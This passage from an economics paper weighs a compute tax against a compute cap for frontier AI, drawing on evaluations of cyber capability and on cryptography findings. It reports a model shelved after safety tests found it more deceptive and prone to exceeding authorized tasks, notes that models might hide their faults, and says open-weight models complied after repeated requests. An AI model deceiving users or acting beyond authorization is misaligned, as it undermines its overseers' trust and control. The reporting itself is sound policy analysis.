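How far the curve shifts depends partly on defense. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare defenses, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Greater efficiency shortens that time. The extra harm may be small in fields where defenders can keep up, but Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favor attackers.

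If a discovery made capability 30 cheaper and added 9 to the harm from each unit, φ would be 0.3. With the slopes in the running example, the tax and the cap tie at φ = 0.375, so a tax would still be slightly better.

### When the regulator limits compute

Regulators may find it hard to limit capability directly, because a tax or a tradable cap needs a quantity they can add up across firms. Compute is much easier to count. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend compute as a point of control partly because governments can measure and verify it, although they list progress in algorithms and hardware among its limitations. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and consider capability a better proxy. They would use compute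 only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

When activity is C, a rise in A changes what each unit of activity does. Its effect on value depends on the elasticity of demand for capability, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If ε is constant, the gross marginal value of capability is proportional to K^(−1/ε). Another unit of compute produces A units of capability, so its gross marginal value is proportional to

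A × (AC)^(−1/ε) = A^(1 − 1/ε) × C^(−1/ε).

For a given amount of compute, this rises with A only if demand is elastic (ε > 1). As A rises, each unit of compute produces more capability, but each unit of capability is worth less because there is more of it. The first effect is stronger when demand is elastic.

The two effects on damage reinforce each other. Suppose the harm from another unit of capability is proportional to K. The marginal damage of compute is then proportional to A × AC, or A²C. If A doubles, another unit of compute adds twice as much capability, and each added unit does twice as much harm because the world already has twice as much capability. Marginal damage therefore rises fourfold.

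Gross marginal value rises by a factor of only 1.41 if ε is 2, stays the same if ε is 1, and halves if ε is 0.5. Greater efficiency therefore produces a positive correlation when demand is elastic and a negative one when it is inelastic. In the inelastic case, AI gets more dangerous while compute becomes less costly to give up, which is what "cheaper but more dangerous" seemed to describe.

An example shows how large φ can be. At the planned level of 30 units, gross marginal value is 100, compute costs 60, and both net value and marginal damage are 40. An unexpected 1 percent rise in A raises marginal damage by about 2 percent, or 0.8. If ε is 2, gross marginal value rises by about half a percent, or 0.5, so φ is 1.6. If ε is 0.5, gross marginal value falls by about 1, so φ is −0.8.

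Now suppose efficiency turns out 10 percent higher than expected:

| Elasticity of demand | Ideal compute | Compute under a tax of 40 | Compute under a cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 30 |

The ideal amount of compute falls whether demand for capability is elastic or inelastic. If demand is elastic, developers paying the tax use more compute, so the cap comes closer to the ideal. The tax comes closer when demand is inelastic, because developers need less compute to supply the capability their customers want and therefore use less.

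The general formula for a small surprise in efficiency is

φ = 2s/(1 − 1/ε),

where s is the share of gross value left after paying for the last unit of compute, or 0.4 in the example. At the planned level this remainder equals marginal damage, which is also the right tax. If s is above one quarter, φ is above ½ for every elasticity greater than 1, and a cap is better whatever the slopes. This happens when the right tax is more than a third of the price of compute. If each unit of capability did the same harm however much there was, the 2 in the formula would become 1, and the tax would have to exceed the full price of compute to give the same guarantee.

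The formula makes φ very large when ε is only slightly above 1, but the choice between a tax and a cap then matters little. The value of compute barely changes, so developers paying a tax barely respond, and both policies lead to almost the same activity.

These results depend on harm growing smoothly with capability, but Pilz and colleagues note that capabilities can emerge abruptly. Suppose developers lose control of their models when K reaches 60. A cap of 30 units of compute is safe while A is 1, but if A doubles, the same cap lets K reach 60. Weitzman's argument for a cap in such cases works for AI only if the cap limits the quantity that triggers the damage, which here is K. A cap on compute is safe only if the regulator doesn't underestimate efficiency. FLOPs are therefore an unstable measure of danger, just as Irwin and colleagues consider them an unstable measure of the economic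 value AI displaces.

### When demand for compute is elastic

An elasticity of 1 is also the threshold for the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. With ε above 1, developers who pay a fixed price for compute use more of it when each unit does more. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, find nearly the same threshold for cryptocurrency mining. Replacing the wasteful computation in Bitcoin mining with useful computation would increase electricity use if demand for useful computation is elastic and the mining reward is small compared with the market for that computation.

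Hull and Sattath collect elasticity estimates for cloud computing that range from about 0.5 to 1.2. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above 1 for language models. Because these estimates fall on both sides of 1, the sign of the correlation remains in doubt.

There are arguments for a higher elasticity. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) points out that reasoning models can always use more compute to think for longer or search more widely, so demand has no natural saturation point. But demand can lack a saturation point and still be inelastic. With ε at 0.5, customers would always want more capability at a lower price, but doubling the amount of capability would cut its marginal value to a quarter, so a unit of compute that produced twice as much capability would be worth half as much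 as before.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) has a stronger argument. As tokens get cheaper, firms adopt more complex AI agents that use more tokens, which shifts the demand curve outward. This takes time, so the relevant elasticity probably depends on how long the regulator waits between revisions. A regulator that leaves a compute tax unchanged for five years should expect demand to respond more to efficiency gains than one that revises it every year.

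The effect also depends on how strict regulation is. Amir and colleagues study one innovation with the same structure as the AI model, in which emissions equal energy use divided by an efficiency parameter, just as compute equals capability divided by A. They prove that raising this parameter lowers marginal abatement cost when the emissions limit is lax and raises it when the limit is tight. Under a lax limit, firms already have nearly all the energy they want, so greater efficiency reduces their need for the last unit of emissions. Under a tight limit, energy is scarce, so each permitted unit of emissions is worth more if it yields more energy.

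The straight-line demand in the running example behaves the same way. Gross marginal value is 160 − 2E, and its elasticity is 1 at 40 units. A small gain in efficiency makes compute more valuable below that level and less valuable above it. The planned level of 30 is in the lower range. A regulator that wants deep cuts in compute is therefore more likely to face positive correlation than one that wants to trim the total slightly.

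### Which surprises lead to which correlation

Surprises can come from sources other than efficiency. The table shows how several kinds of surprise would shift the two curves at a given level of activity. A plus sign means a curve rises, a minus sign means it falls, and a zero means it doesn't move.

| Surprise | Marginal abatement cost | Marginal damage | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms, compute regulated, ε above 1 | + | + | + |
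| Better algorithms, compute regulated, ε below 1 | − | + | − |
| Better algorithms, capability regulated | + | 0, or + if outsiders can copy more easily | 0 or + |
| Cheaper chips | + | 0, or + if outsiders can copy more easily | 0 or + |
| Stronger demand | + | 0, or + if the new uses are riskier | 0 or + |
| Cheaper safeguards that developers adopt | + | − | − |
| Bad safety findings | 0, or − if customers or developers pull back | + | 0 or − |

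Better chips and better algorithms both make AI capability cheaper, but they have very different effects under a compute tax or cap. A cheaper chip that does the same arithmetic lowers the cost of a unit of compute without changing what that unit can do. A better algorithm increases what the unit can do, and so how much harm it can cause.

Stronger demand increases the value of compute without necessarily making each unit more harmful. The damage curve may not move if more people want help with their spreadsheets, but it would rise if the new customers were putting AI in charge of power grids. Private value can also come at other people's expense. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading as an example of a contest in which a slight edge over a rival brings large rewards. If demand for compute surges because traders want to outdo each other, part of each trader's gain is a loss to others,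 so harm rises with private value.

Cheaper safeguards are the clearest source of negative correlation. If developers already pay for some protection against misuse, perhaps because the law or their customers require it, a fall in its price makes compute more profitable, just as a fall in chip prices does. If developers then add more protection, each unit of compute does less harm.

The effect could differ under Christoph's risk-weighted cap. Cheaper safeguards would work much like a scrubber there and could lower the marginal abatement cost of risk-weighted compute. If the risk weights were accurate, harm per weighted unit would stay the same, and the covariance would be zero.

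Bad safety findings raise the damage curve but don't necessarily change what compute is worth to developers. If they don't change it, they are a reason to make a tax or a cap stricter, but not to prefer one to the other. Some findings raise both the damage curve and the value of compute. A test showing that a model can find unknown software flaws does this, because attackers could exploit such flaws and companies could repair them in their own systems.

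If these surprises are independent, the overall φ is the average of their individual φ values, weighted by each one's share of the variance of the cost shock, so a surprise that leaves abatement cost unchanged has no weight. Suppose better algorithms have a φ of 1.6, as in the example with an elasticity of 2, and cheaper chips have a φ of zero. If algorithms account for a quarter of the cost variance and chips for the rest, the overall φ is 0.4.

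At 30 units in that example, marginal damage rises by 1.33 per unit of compute and marginal abatement cost falls by 1.67, so b/f is 0.8 and the slope rule favors a tax. But the cap is better once φ exceeds 0.1, and algorithms would need to account for only one sixteenth of the cost variance to reach that threshold.

### When developers heed the danger

The analysis so far assumes that developers ignore the harm they do to others. But they may fear lawsuits, care about their reputation or not want to cause a disaster. Each motive makes them respond to danger as well as profit.

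Suppose developers act as if they bore a share h of the harm, and they learn of the damage shock before the regulator can react. When η is positive, another unit of compute becomes less attractive to them by hη. The cost shock becomes θ − hη. The damage they still ignore shifts by (1 − h)η, so the covariance becomes

(1 − h)[cov(θ, η) − h var(η)].

If the original covariance is positive, self-restraint lowers it in two ways. Developers ignore less of the harm, so the ignored part rises less with value. They also cut back on compute when they learn that it is more dangerous, which can make the correlation negative even if value and danger are unrelated.

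In the earlier example where θ was ±10, η was ±8 and their signs matched three times in four, φ was 0.4 and the cap was better than the tax by 1.25. If developers take a quarter of the harm into account, the covariance falls from 40 to 18 and φ falls to about 0.21. This also changes the slopes slightly, and the tax becomes better than the cap by about 7.8. The tax should fall from 40 to 30, because developers already account for the other 10.

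The real value of h is probably above zero but far below one. Koessler and colleagues found that many frontier companies seem to consider possible harms and benefits to society in major decisions, but had not set clear limits on the risk they would accept. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that a regulator approve frontier models before release, notes that companies face some liability for negligence, which adds to their costs when they take risks. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so liability covers a smaller share of a catastrophe than of an ordinary accident.

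h may not be constant either. *Certified Safe* also warns that intense competition leads developers to skimp on safety. If competition intensifies as compute becomes more valuable, developers may ignore the most harm when they have the most to gain from expanding, which would raise φ again.

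## What the evidence says about value and danger moving together

To estimate φ, a regulator would need a record of its forecast errors. Before each regulatory period, it would write down its forecasts of the value of another unit of compute and the harm that unit would do, at a stated level of activity. Afterwards, it would compare both forecasts with what happened. If it had mostly underestimated harm in the same periods that it underestimated value, φ would be positive.

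Nobody seems to have kept such a record for AI. There is plenty of evidence on prices, efficiency, benchmark scores and dangerous skills, along with a few informative incidents. Some of it, mainly from cybersecurity, supports a positive correlation. But most of it describes trends, and a trend the regulator foresaw does not affect φ.

### Trends can look like correlation

Suppose the regulator forecasts that the thirtieth unit of compute will have a net value of 40, 50, 60 and 70 over the next four years, and that its marginal damage will be the same. Value turns out to be 42, 48, 62 and 68, and damage 41, 51, 59 and 69. The regulator's errors were therefore +2, −2, +2 and −2 for value and +1, +1, −1 and −1 for damage. These errors are uncorrelated, so φ is zero and the slope rule applies. The value and damage series themselves have a correlation coefficient of 0.98, and the best-fitting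 line through them rises by 0.96 units of damage per unit of value. Anyone who mistook 0.96 for φ would choose a cap no matter how flat the damage curve was.

Much of what people know about AI progress has the same weakness. The research group Epoch AI tracks the industry's main trends, and many of them are very regular. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The group's index of general capability has risen by about 14 points a year, almost in a straight line, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, as the group had projected, so even that increase would not have surprised a regulator that believed the projection.

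Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how models rank on 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for two in different fields, so a model that is better at one kind of work is usually better at others. But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlation for benchmarks that cover a long period. φ depends on whether a model that is unusually useful for its release date is also unusually dangerous for its release date.

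### How badly a regulator could misjudge efficiency

The efficiency of compute, A, is probably the largest source of surprise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this interval implies a standard deviation of a factor of about 3.5. A regulator that planned for the best guess could easily find after a year that each unit of compute did three times as much as expected, or a third as much.

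This uncertainty is about the present rate of progress, not a history of failed forecasts. It still counts toward θ because laboratories know what their own training methods achieve, while outsiders have to infer this from a few models whose training compute they often have to guess, using benchmarks that models soon max out. The essay acknowledges that its results are fragile. An earlier paper by the same author assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and a critic argued that this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

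Estimates of algorithmic progress have also changed a lot. In February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected three well-known figures, which implied that the required compute or cost halved every six to eight months. They did not all measure the same thing, since one concerned training and another the cost of running finished models. But a regulator could reasonably have inferred a threefold gain per year from them and planned for a ninefold improvement over two years. If the gain had been tenfold per year, the improvement would have been a hundredfold.

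*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. This is the rate that matters for outsiders who copy frontier models. The estimate is 60-fold a year under one summary of the data and 16-fold under another. The post forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Its author had expected considerably less before doing the analysis.

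Some of the measured progress may come from greater scale rather than from a shock. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments that compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If better methods help more at larger scale, A rises partly because developers use more compute, and that part of the rise belongs in the slopes of the curves, not in φ. A cap on compute would then also slow efficiency gains, which makes the cap less likely to become too loose.

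Price data point to surprises of a similar size. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and estimated that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps profit margins thin. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost still fell by a factor of three a year.

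Rates of price decline vary widely around the average. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of achieving the best scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest scores fell 1.7-fold. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) later called those figures less than ideal, partly because they ignored how many more tokens reasoning models produce, and estimated a decline of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

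Hardware progress is steadier but can still be hard to predict. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, but it barely moved until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over. A regulator that extrapolated from either part of that period would have been wrong about the other.

### Whether cheaper capability leads to more compute

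If a regulator limits compute, better algorithms raise the value of a unit of compute only when demand for capability is elastic. Spending figures suggest that this demand is very elastic. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also found that while any given level of performance was getting cheaper, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

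Customers seem to trade up in the same way. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold, but the average price weighted by customers' usage had stayed relatively flat. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, but showed no clear decline for flagship models.

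None of this establishes that demand is elastic. Companies may be buying more because they have learned to use AI, or because new models can do jobs that old ones could not do at any price. Those are shifts in the demand curve, and Epoch AI's finding that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply suggests they are large. Much of the spending is also a bet on future earnings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that in June, the capital spending of five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow within months. That kind of investment depends on what executives and lenders expect AI to earn years from now, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to an unexpected change in efficiency this year.

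Studies that try to hold other things equal find much weaker responses. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above 1, which they call preliminary. Lisk (2026) estimates an average of 0.78, but the figure rises to 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the potential market. Whether the estimate is above or below the threshold of 1 therefore depends on an assumption that can't be verified. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from the model marketplace OpenRouter, calls demand inelastic overall. It finds some signs of the Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people began to use for many more tasks.

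Lisk's figures probably overstate the relevant elasticity in one respect, because they measure how much a provider gains when it alone lowers a price, and some of that gain comes from its rivals. An efficiency improvement that all developers share lowers every price, so no provider takes customers from another. The figures may understate the elasticity in another respect, because demand takes time to adjust. A customer's decision to buy more tokens is also very different from a developer's decision to start a larger training run, which may depend more on fear of falling behind than on this month's token sales.

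### The falling price of a cyberattack

The best data on dangerous capabilities are for cybersecurity, because evaluators can check whether an attack on a test system worked. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those a data analyst might manage to those that require deep expertise. Models had five attempts at each task. A longer test simulated a corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

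Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models that had come out four or five months earlier on the short tasks. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. The open models were also cheaper to run:

| Open-weight model and closed comparison | Cost per solved task, closed | Cost per solved task, open | Cost of one long network run, closed | Cost of one long network run, open |
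|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $6.12 | $85 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $0.28 | $85 | $1.19 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. They use the developers' advertised prices, and a network run costs the same whether or not the attack gets far. Even so, the fall from $12.50 to 28 cents in under half a year is much larger than a regulator would have expected from most estimates of AI price trends.

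Attacks on real software are more expensive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. When developers publish a security fix before users receive the update, the fix reveals the flaw. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

These results suggest that dangerous skills get cheaper along with useful ones, and that they soon reach people whom a tax or cap on frontier developers would not cover. It is harder to say whether access is spreading faster than a regulator would have forecast. AISI found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in 2025, but Epoch AI's general index shows open models falling slightly further behind over a similar period, from about three months to four. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months. *Import AI 452* reports a similar estimate from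 a study in which an earlier model, GLM-5, trailed by 5.7 months on offensive tasks.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. CAISI, the US government's testing center, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but considered it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A regulator that relied on public benchmarks might therefore overestimate how quickly danger spreads.

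### Surprises that raised value and danger together

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, is the closest thing to a measured surprise in cyber capability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a trend through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). A regulator that had extrapolated the trend would have underestimated both models.

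The same model was very useful to defenders. Anthropic gave companies up to $100 million in credits to find flaws in their own software. Across 21 major organizations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of its penetration testing in less than three weeks.

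It is less clear that the model's value exceeded forecasts by as much as its danger did. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Companies mainly want to find flaws and fix them, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at that, because the credits also paid for much more searching than before. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. If the model's main advantage was in building attacks, its danger may have increased more than its value.

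But skill at attack also has some value to defenders. A model that can build a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves engineers from investigating false alarms. Attack and defense skills are hard to separate, so unexpected gains in cyber capability are likely to raise both the cost and damage curves.

Value and danger are linked even more closely in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems then in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the first result by running the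 attack for a few hours, but checking the second required much more expert attention.

By December the threat had come closer to everyday systems. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography are unaffected. Even so, both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

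Here an advance in mathematical reasoning raised both value and hazard. A model that can find a weakness in a cipher can help its owners replace the cipher before someone else breaks it, and the same ability has obvious uses in science and engineering. Attackers could also use it to expose other people's secrets. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which matters for a tax or a tradable cap because both regulate total activity. Surprises elsewhere may partly offset a surprise at a single developer, but an advance that reaches several leading developers at about the same time changes the total.

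The discovery raises expected harm mainly through outsiders. If open-weight models matched this ability after AISI's lag of four to seven months, they would do so between April and July 2027, around when the companies finish their own transition. The real delay could be longer, because AISI counts from a model's release and these models were still unreleased. Organizations that switch more slowly would remain exposed in either case.

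Both cases show that the shocks can have the same sign, but neither gives a value for φ, because nobody has estimated the extra harm or the extra value in money terms. Both also came to public attention because the results were dramatic. Advances that make AI more useful but no more dangerous, such as better spreadsheet skills, don't prompt joint statements, so a regulator that learned only from striking announcements would overestimate the correlation.

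### When danger and value part ways

In one biology study, general progress in AI did not clearly raise danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. The help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

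This is stronger evidence than a written exam, because a beginner can still spoil an experiment when the model knows the right procedure. It suggests that years of rising scores had added less to the danger from novices than one might have feared. However, a trial of this size could have missed a small effect, and it tested beginners rather than trained scientists. The models are also well over a year old, and at the pace of Epoch AI's index, the frontier has since risen about 20 points. The trial is therefore a reason to keep φ low for one kind of harm in mid-2025, but not for all biological risk in late 2026.

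More capable AI can reduce harm by improving defense. In August, AI companies and others signed a letter about the rise they expected in AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they thought AI was already giving defenders new ways to repair weaknesses that had built up over years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). When a company fixes software that millions of people use, most of the benefit goes to others. An unexpectedly capable model could therefore be worth more to its developer while lowering the expected harm from each unit of compute, which would make φ negative.

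Much depends on how quickly people install the fixes. The Firefox experiment shows how a fix can help attackers before it protects users. As open-weight models catch up, an advance that reduced harm in its first months could start to increase it. The covariance would then depend on the length of the regulatory period.

Safeguards can also weaken the link between what a model can do and what its users can do with it. With a closed model, the developer can watch for misuse, screen requests, ban users and improve these measures after release. OpenAI went further in September with its Astra model. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company judged that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and planned to release it broadly while initially limiting its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. That limit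 reduces harm but also loses some sales, and both effects lower φ.

These measures do little for open-weight models. AISI's evaluators met almost no resistance from the ones they tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after they repeated the request a few times. Better safeguards at the frontier therefore lower φ most in the first few months after a capability appears, before others can download a similar model.

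The clearest example of negative correlation is OpenAI's decision to call off the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

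The compute that went into GPT-6.1 Astra therefore turned out to be both more dangerous and less valuable than OpenAI had expected. It was less valuable partly because OpenAI heeded the danger, and partly because customers have little use for an agent that misleads its user or does things nobody asked for. Misuse is different, because the skills that help criminals are often the ones that honest customers pay for. Surprises about misuse are thus more likely to be positively correlated with value, and surprises about misalignment are more likely to be negatively correlated with it. The negative correlation could weaken if models learned to do excellent work while hiding their faults, since customers would keep buying them.

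The lost value may also have been modest, because Epoch AI was already testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. And one developer's decision does not show how other developers would respond to bad test results, particularly if rivals were ready to take their customers.

### Whether φ could exceed one half

A cap is better than a tax at any ratio of slopes if φ is above ½. The evidence cannot show whether φ is that high, but it helps show what would have to be true for it to be.

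In the first case, the regulator limits compute, and net value and marginal damage are both 40 at the planned level of activity, as in the earlier example. Suppose surprises in chip prices and demand have a standard deviation of 10 and don't change the harm from each unit. Surprises in efficiency are independent of them and work as before. The values of φ below are illustrative and use a linear approximation that becomes less accurate as surprises grow.

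| Elasticity of demand for capability | φ if efficiency surprises have a standard deviation of 10 percent | Standard deviation at which φ passes ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | about 13 percent |
| 1.10 | 0.07 | about 27 percent |
| 0.78 | −0.21 | none |

The last two rows use Lisk's two elasticities. With an elasticity of 1.10, φ exceeds ½ if efficiency surprises are typically larger than 27 percent, and Epoch AI's interval implies they could be several times that size. With an elasticity of 0.78, φ is not positive however uncertain efficiency is. The same data can therefore support a cap regardless of the slopes or strengthen the case for a tax, depending on the assumed number of potential customers.

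The thresholds also depend on the size of the other surprises and on how harm grows with capability. If surprises in chip prices and demand had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, efficiency surprises would have to be three times as large to take φ past ½. If each unit of capability did the same harm regardless of the total, the thresholds in the first two rows would rise to about 26 and 39 percent. If extra capability added no harm at all, as the biology trial suggests for one group of users, efficiency surprises would create no correlation.

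For a regulator that limits capability, the elasticity of demand no longer matters and the main concern is outsiders. In the earlier example, an unexpected doubling of efficiency added 30 to the net value of a unit of capability. For φ to exceed ½, the same surprise would have to add more than 15 to a marginal damage of 40, an increase of over a third. AISI's lag shortened by roughly that proportion, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but only on cyber tests, and no study shows that harm rises in proportion as the lag shrinks. It seems plausible that φ is above zero here, but concluding that it is above ½ would require evidence that faster copying does a great deal of damage.

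Harm is the weakest part of all these calculations. Evaluators measure what models can do in tests, whereas η is a surprise in the harm that people suffer. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable, so they recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. A regulator can infer little from the $1,000 price of a Firefox exploit about how many criminals would buy one, how many users would still be vulnerable or what they would lose. Without those figures, the regulator cannot convert a seven-month surprise on a cyber index into a sum of money to compare with the extra value.

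Keeping the missing record of forecasts would help, but slowly. A correlation of one sixth is enough to put φ at ½ when damage is three times as uncertain as cost, but a regulator would need about 140 regulatory periods to distinguish that correlation from zero by the usual test of two standard errors. With ten annual periods, the regulator could detect only a correlation above about 0.6. The elasticity of demand for compute and the harm that follows when outsiders copy a frontier model are much quicker to study, and better estimates of either would narrow the range for φ long before the regulator's forecasts could.

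## When a surprise lasts beyond the regulatory period

A better training algorithm remains available after the regulator revises its tax rate. The analysis so far has treated each regulatory period separately, with harm depending only on that period's activity. If a surprise lasts into later periods and harm builds up over several of them, value and danger become positively correlated even when nothing else connects them. Karp and Traeger found this link while studying carbon dioxide, and it led them to challenge the consensus among economists that a tax is the better instrument for climate change.

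### How later use changes the harm done today

Activity, E, is still the compute that developers use in a year to train frontier models. Suppose harm depends on the total over two years, S, perhaps because models from the first year stay in circulation through the second. An additional unit of compute in either year does damage of 10 + 0.5S and, as in the running example, has a net value of 100 − 2E. The regulator therefore plans for 30 units a year, which brings the total to 60 and makes marginal value and marginal damage both 40. For the first year, it must choose between a tax of 40 and a cap of 30. By the second year, it has seen what happened and can reset either one correctly.

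Now an innovation raises the value of an additional unit by 10 in both years, so the regulator will allow 4 more units in the second year than it otherwise would have. Those units raise the total, so each unit used in the first year does 2 more harm than expected, and φ is 0.2. The first year's damage curve has shifted only because developers will use more compute later, since compute is as dangerous as before at any given total.

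An extra unit in the first year also leads the regulator to allow 0.2 fewer in the second. The total therefore rises by 0.8 and marginal damage by 0.4, so b/f is 0.2. By the static test, the tax is better if φ is below 0.4.

But innovations usually spread gradually. If developers can apply only half of this one in the first year, and it raises that year's value by 10, it raises the next year's by 20. The table shows the effect of slower adoption. First-year activity is 35 under the tax and 30 under the cap in every row.

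| Share of the innovation adopted in the first year | Rise in value, first year | Rise in value, second year | φ | Ideal first-year activity | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, but it does not last | 10 | 0 | 0 | 34.2 | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Half | 10 | 20 | 0.4 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A fifth | 10 | 50 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
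| A tenth | 10 | 100 | 2 | 25.8 | 100.8 | 20.8 |

Slow adoption favors a cap because developers respond only to the part of the innovation they can use now, while the harm from today's compute depends on all of it. If they can use a fifth of the innovation at first, the cap is ideal. At 30 units, the value of another unit and the harm it does have both risen from 40 to 50, so activity should stay the same. If they can use only a tenth, activity should ideally fall in the first year, even though compute is already worth more, because it will be worth so much more in the second.

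### The general model

Karp and Traeger extend this reasoning to any number of periods. Let S be the stock of a pollutant and z the distance between technology and its expected trend. Then

Sₜ₊₁ = δSₜ + Eₜ

zₜ = ρzₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where δ is the share of the stock that survives from one period to the next, and ρ is the share of a technology surprise that survives. Damage in each period is proportional to the square of the stock, so each further unit does more harm than the last. The new innovation, ε, is something firms see and the regulator does not. Firms adopt a share α of it immediately and the rest in the next period, so the cost shock, θ, is αε. When the period ends, the regulator works out ε from the permit price under a cap, or from emissions under a tax, and sets the next period's policy with that knowledge.

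Another unit of emissions does harm in every later period. Climate economists call the discounted sum of this harm the social cost of carbon. Measured from the start of the next period, it rises by R × f for each unit added to the stock and by μ for each unit of innovation. If β is today's value of a dollar received next period, a tax beats a cap if and only if
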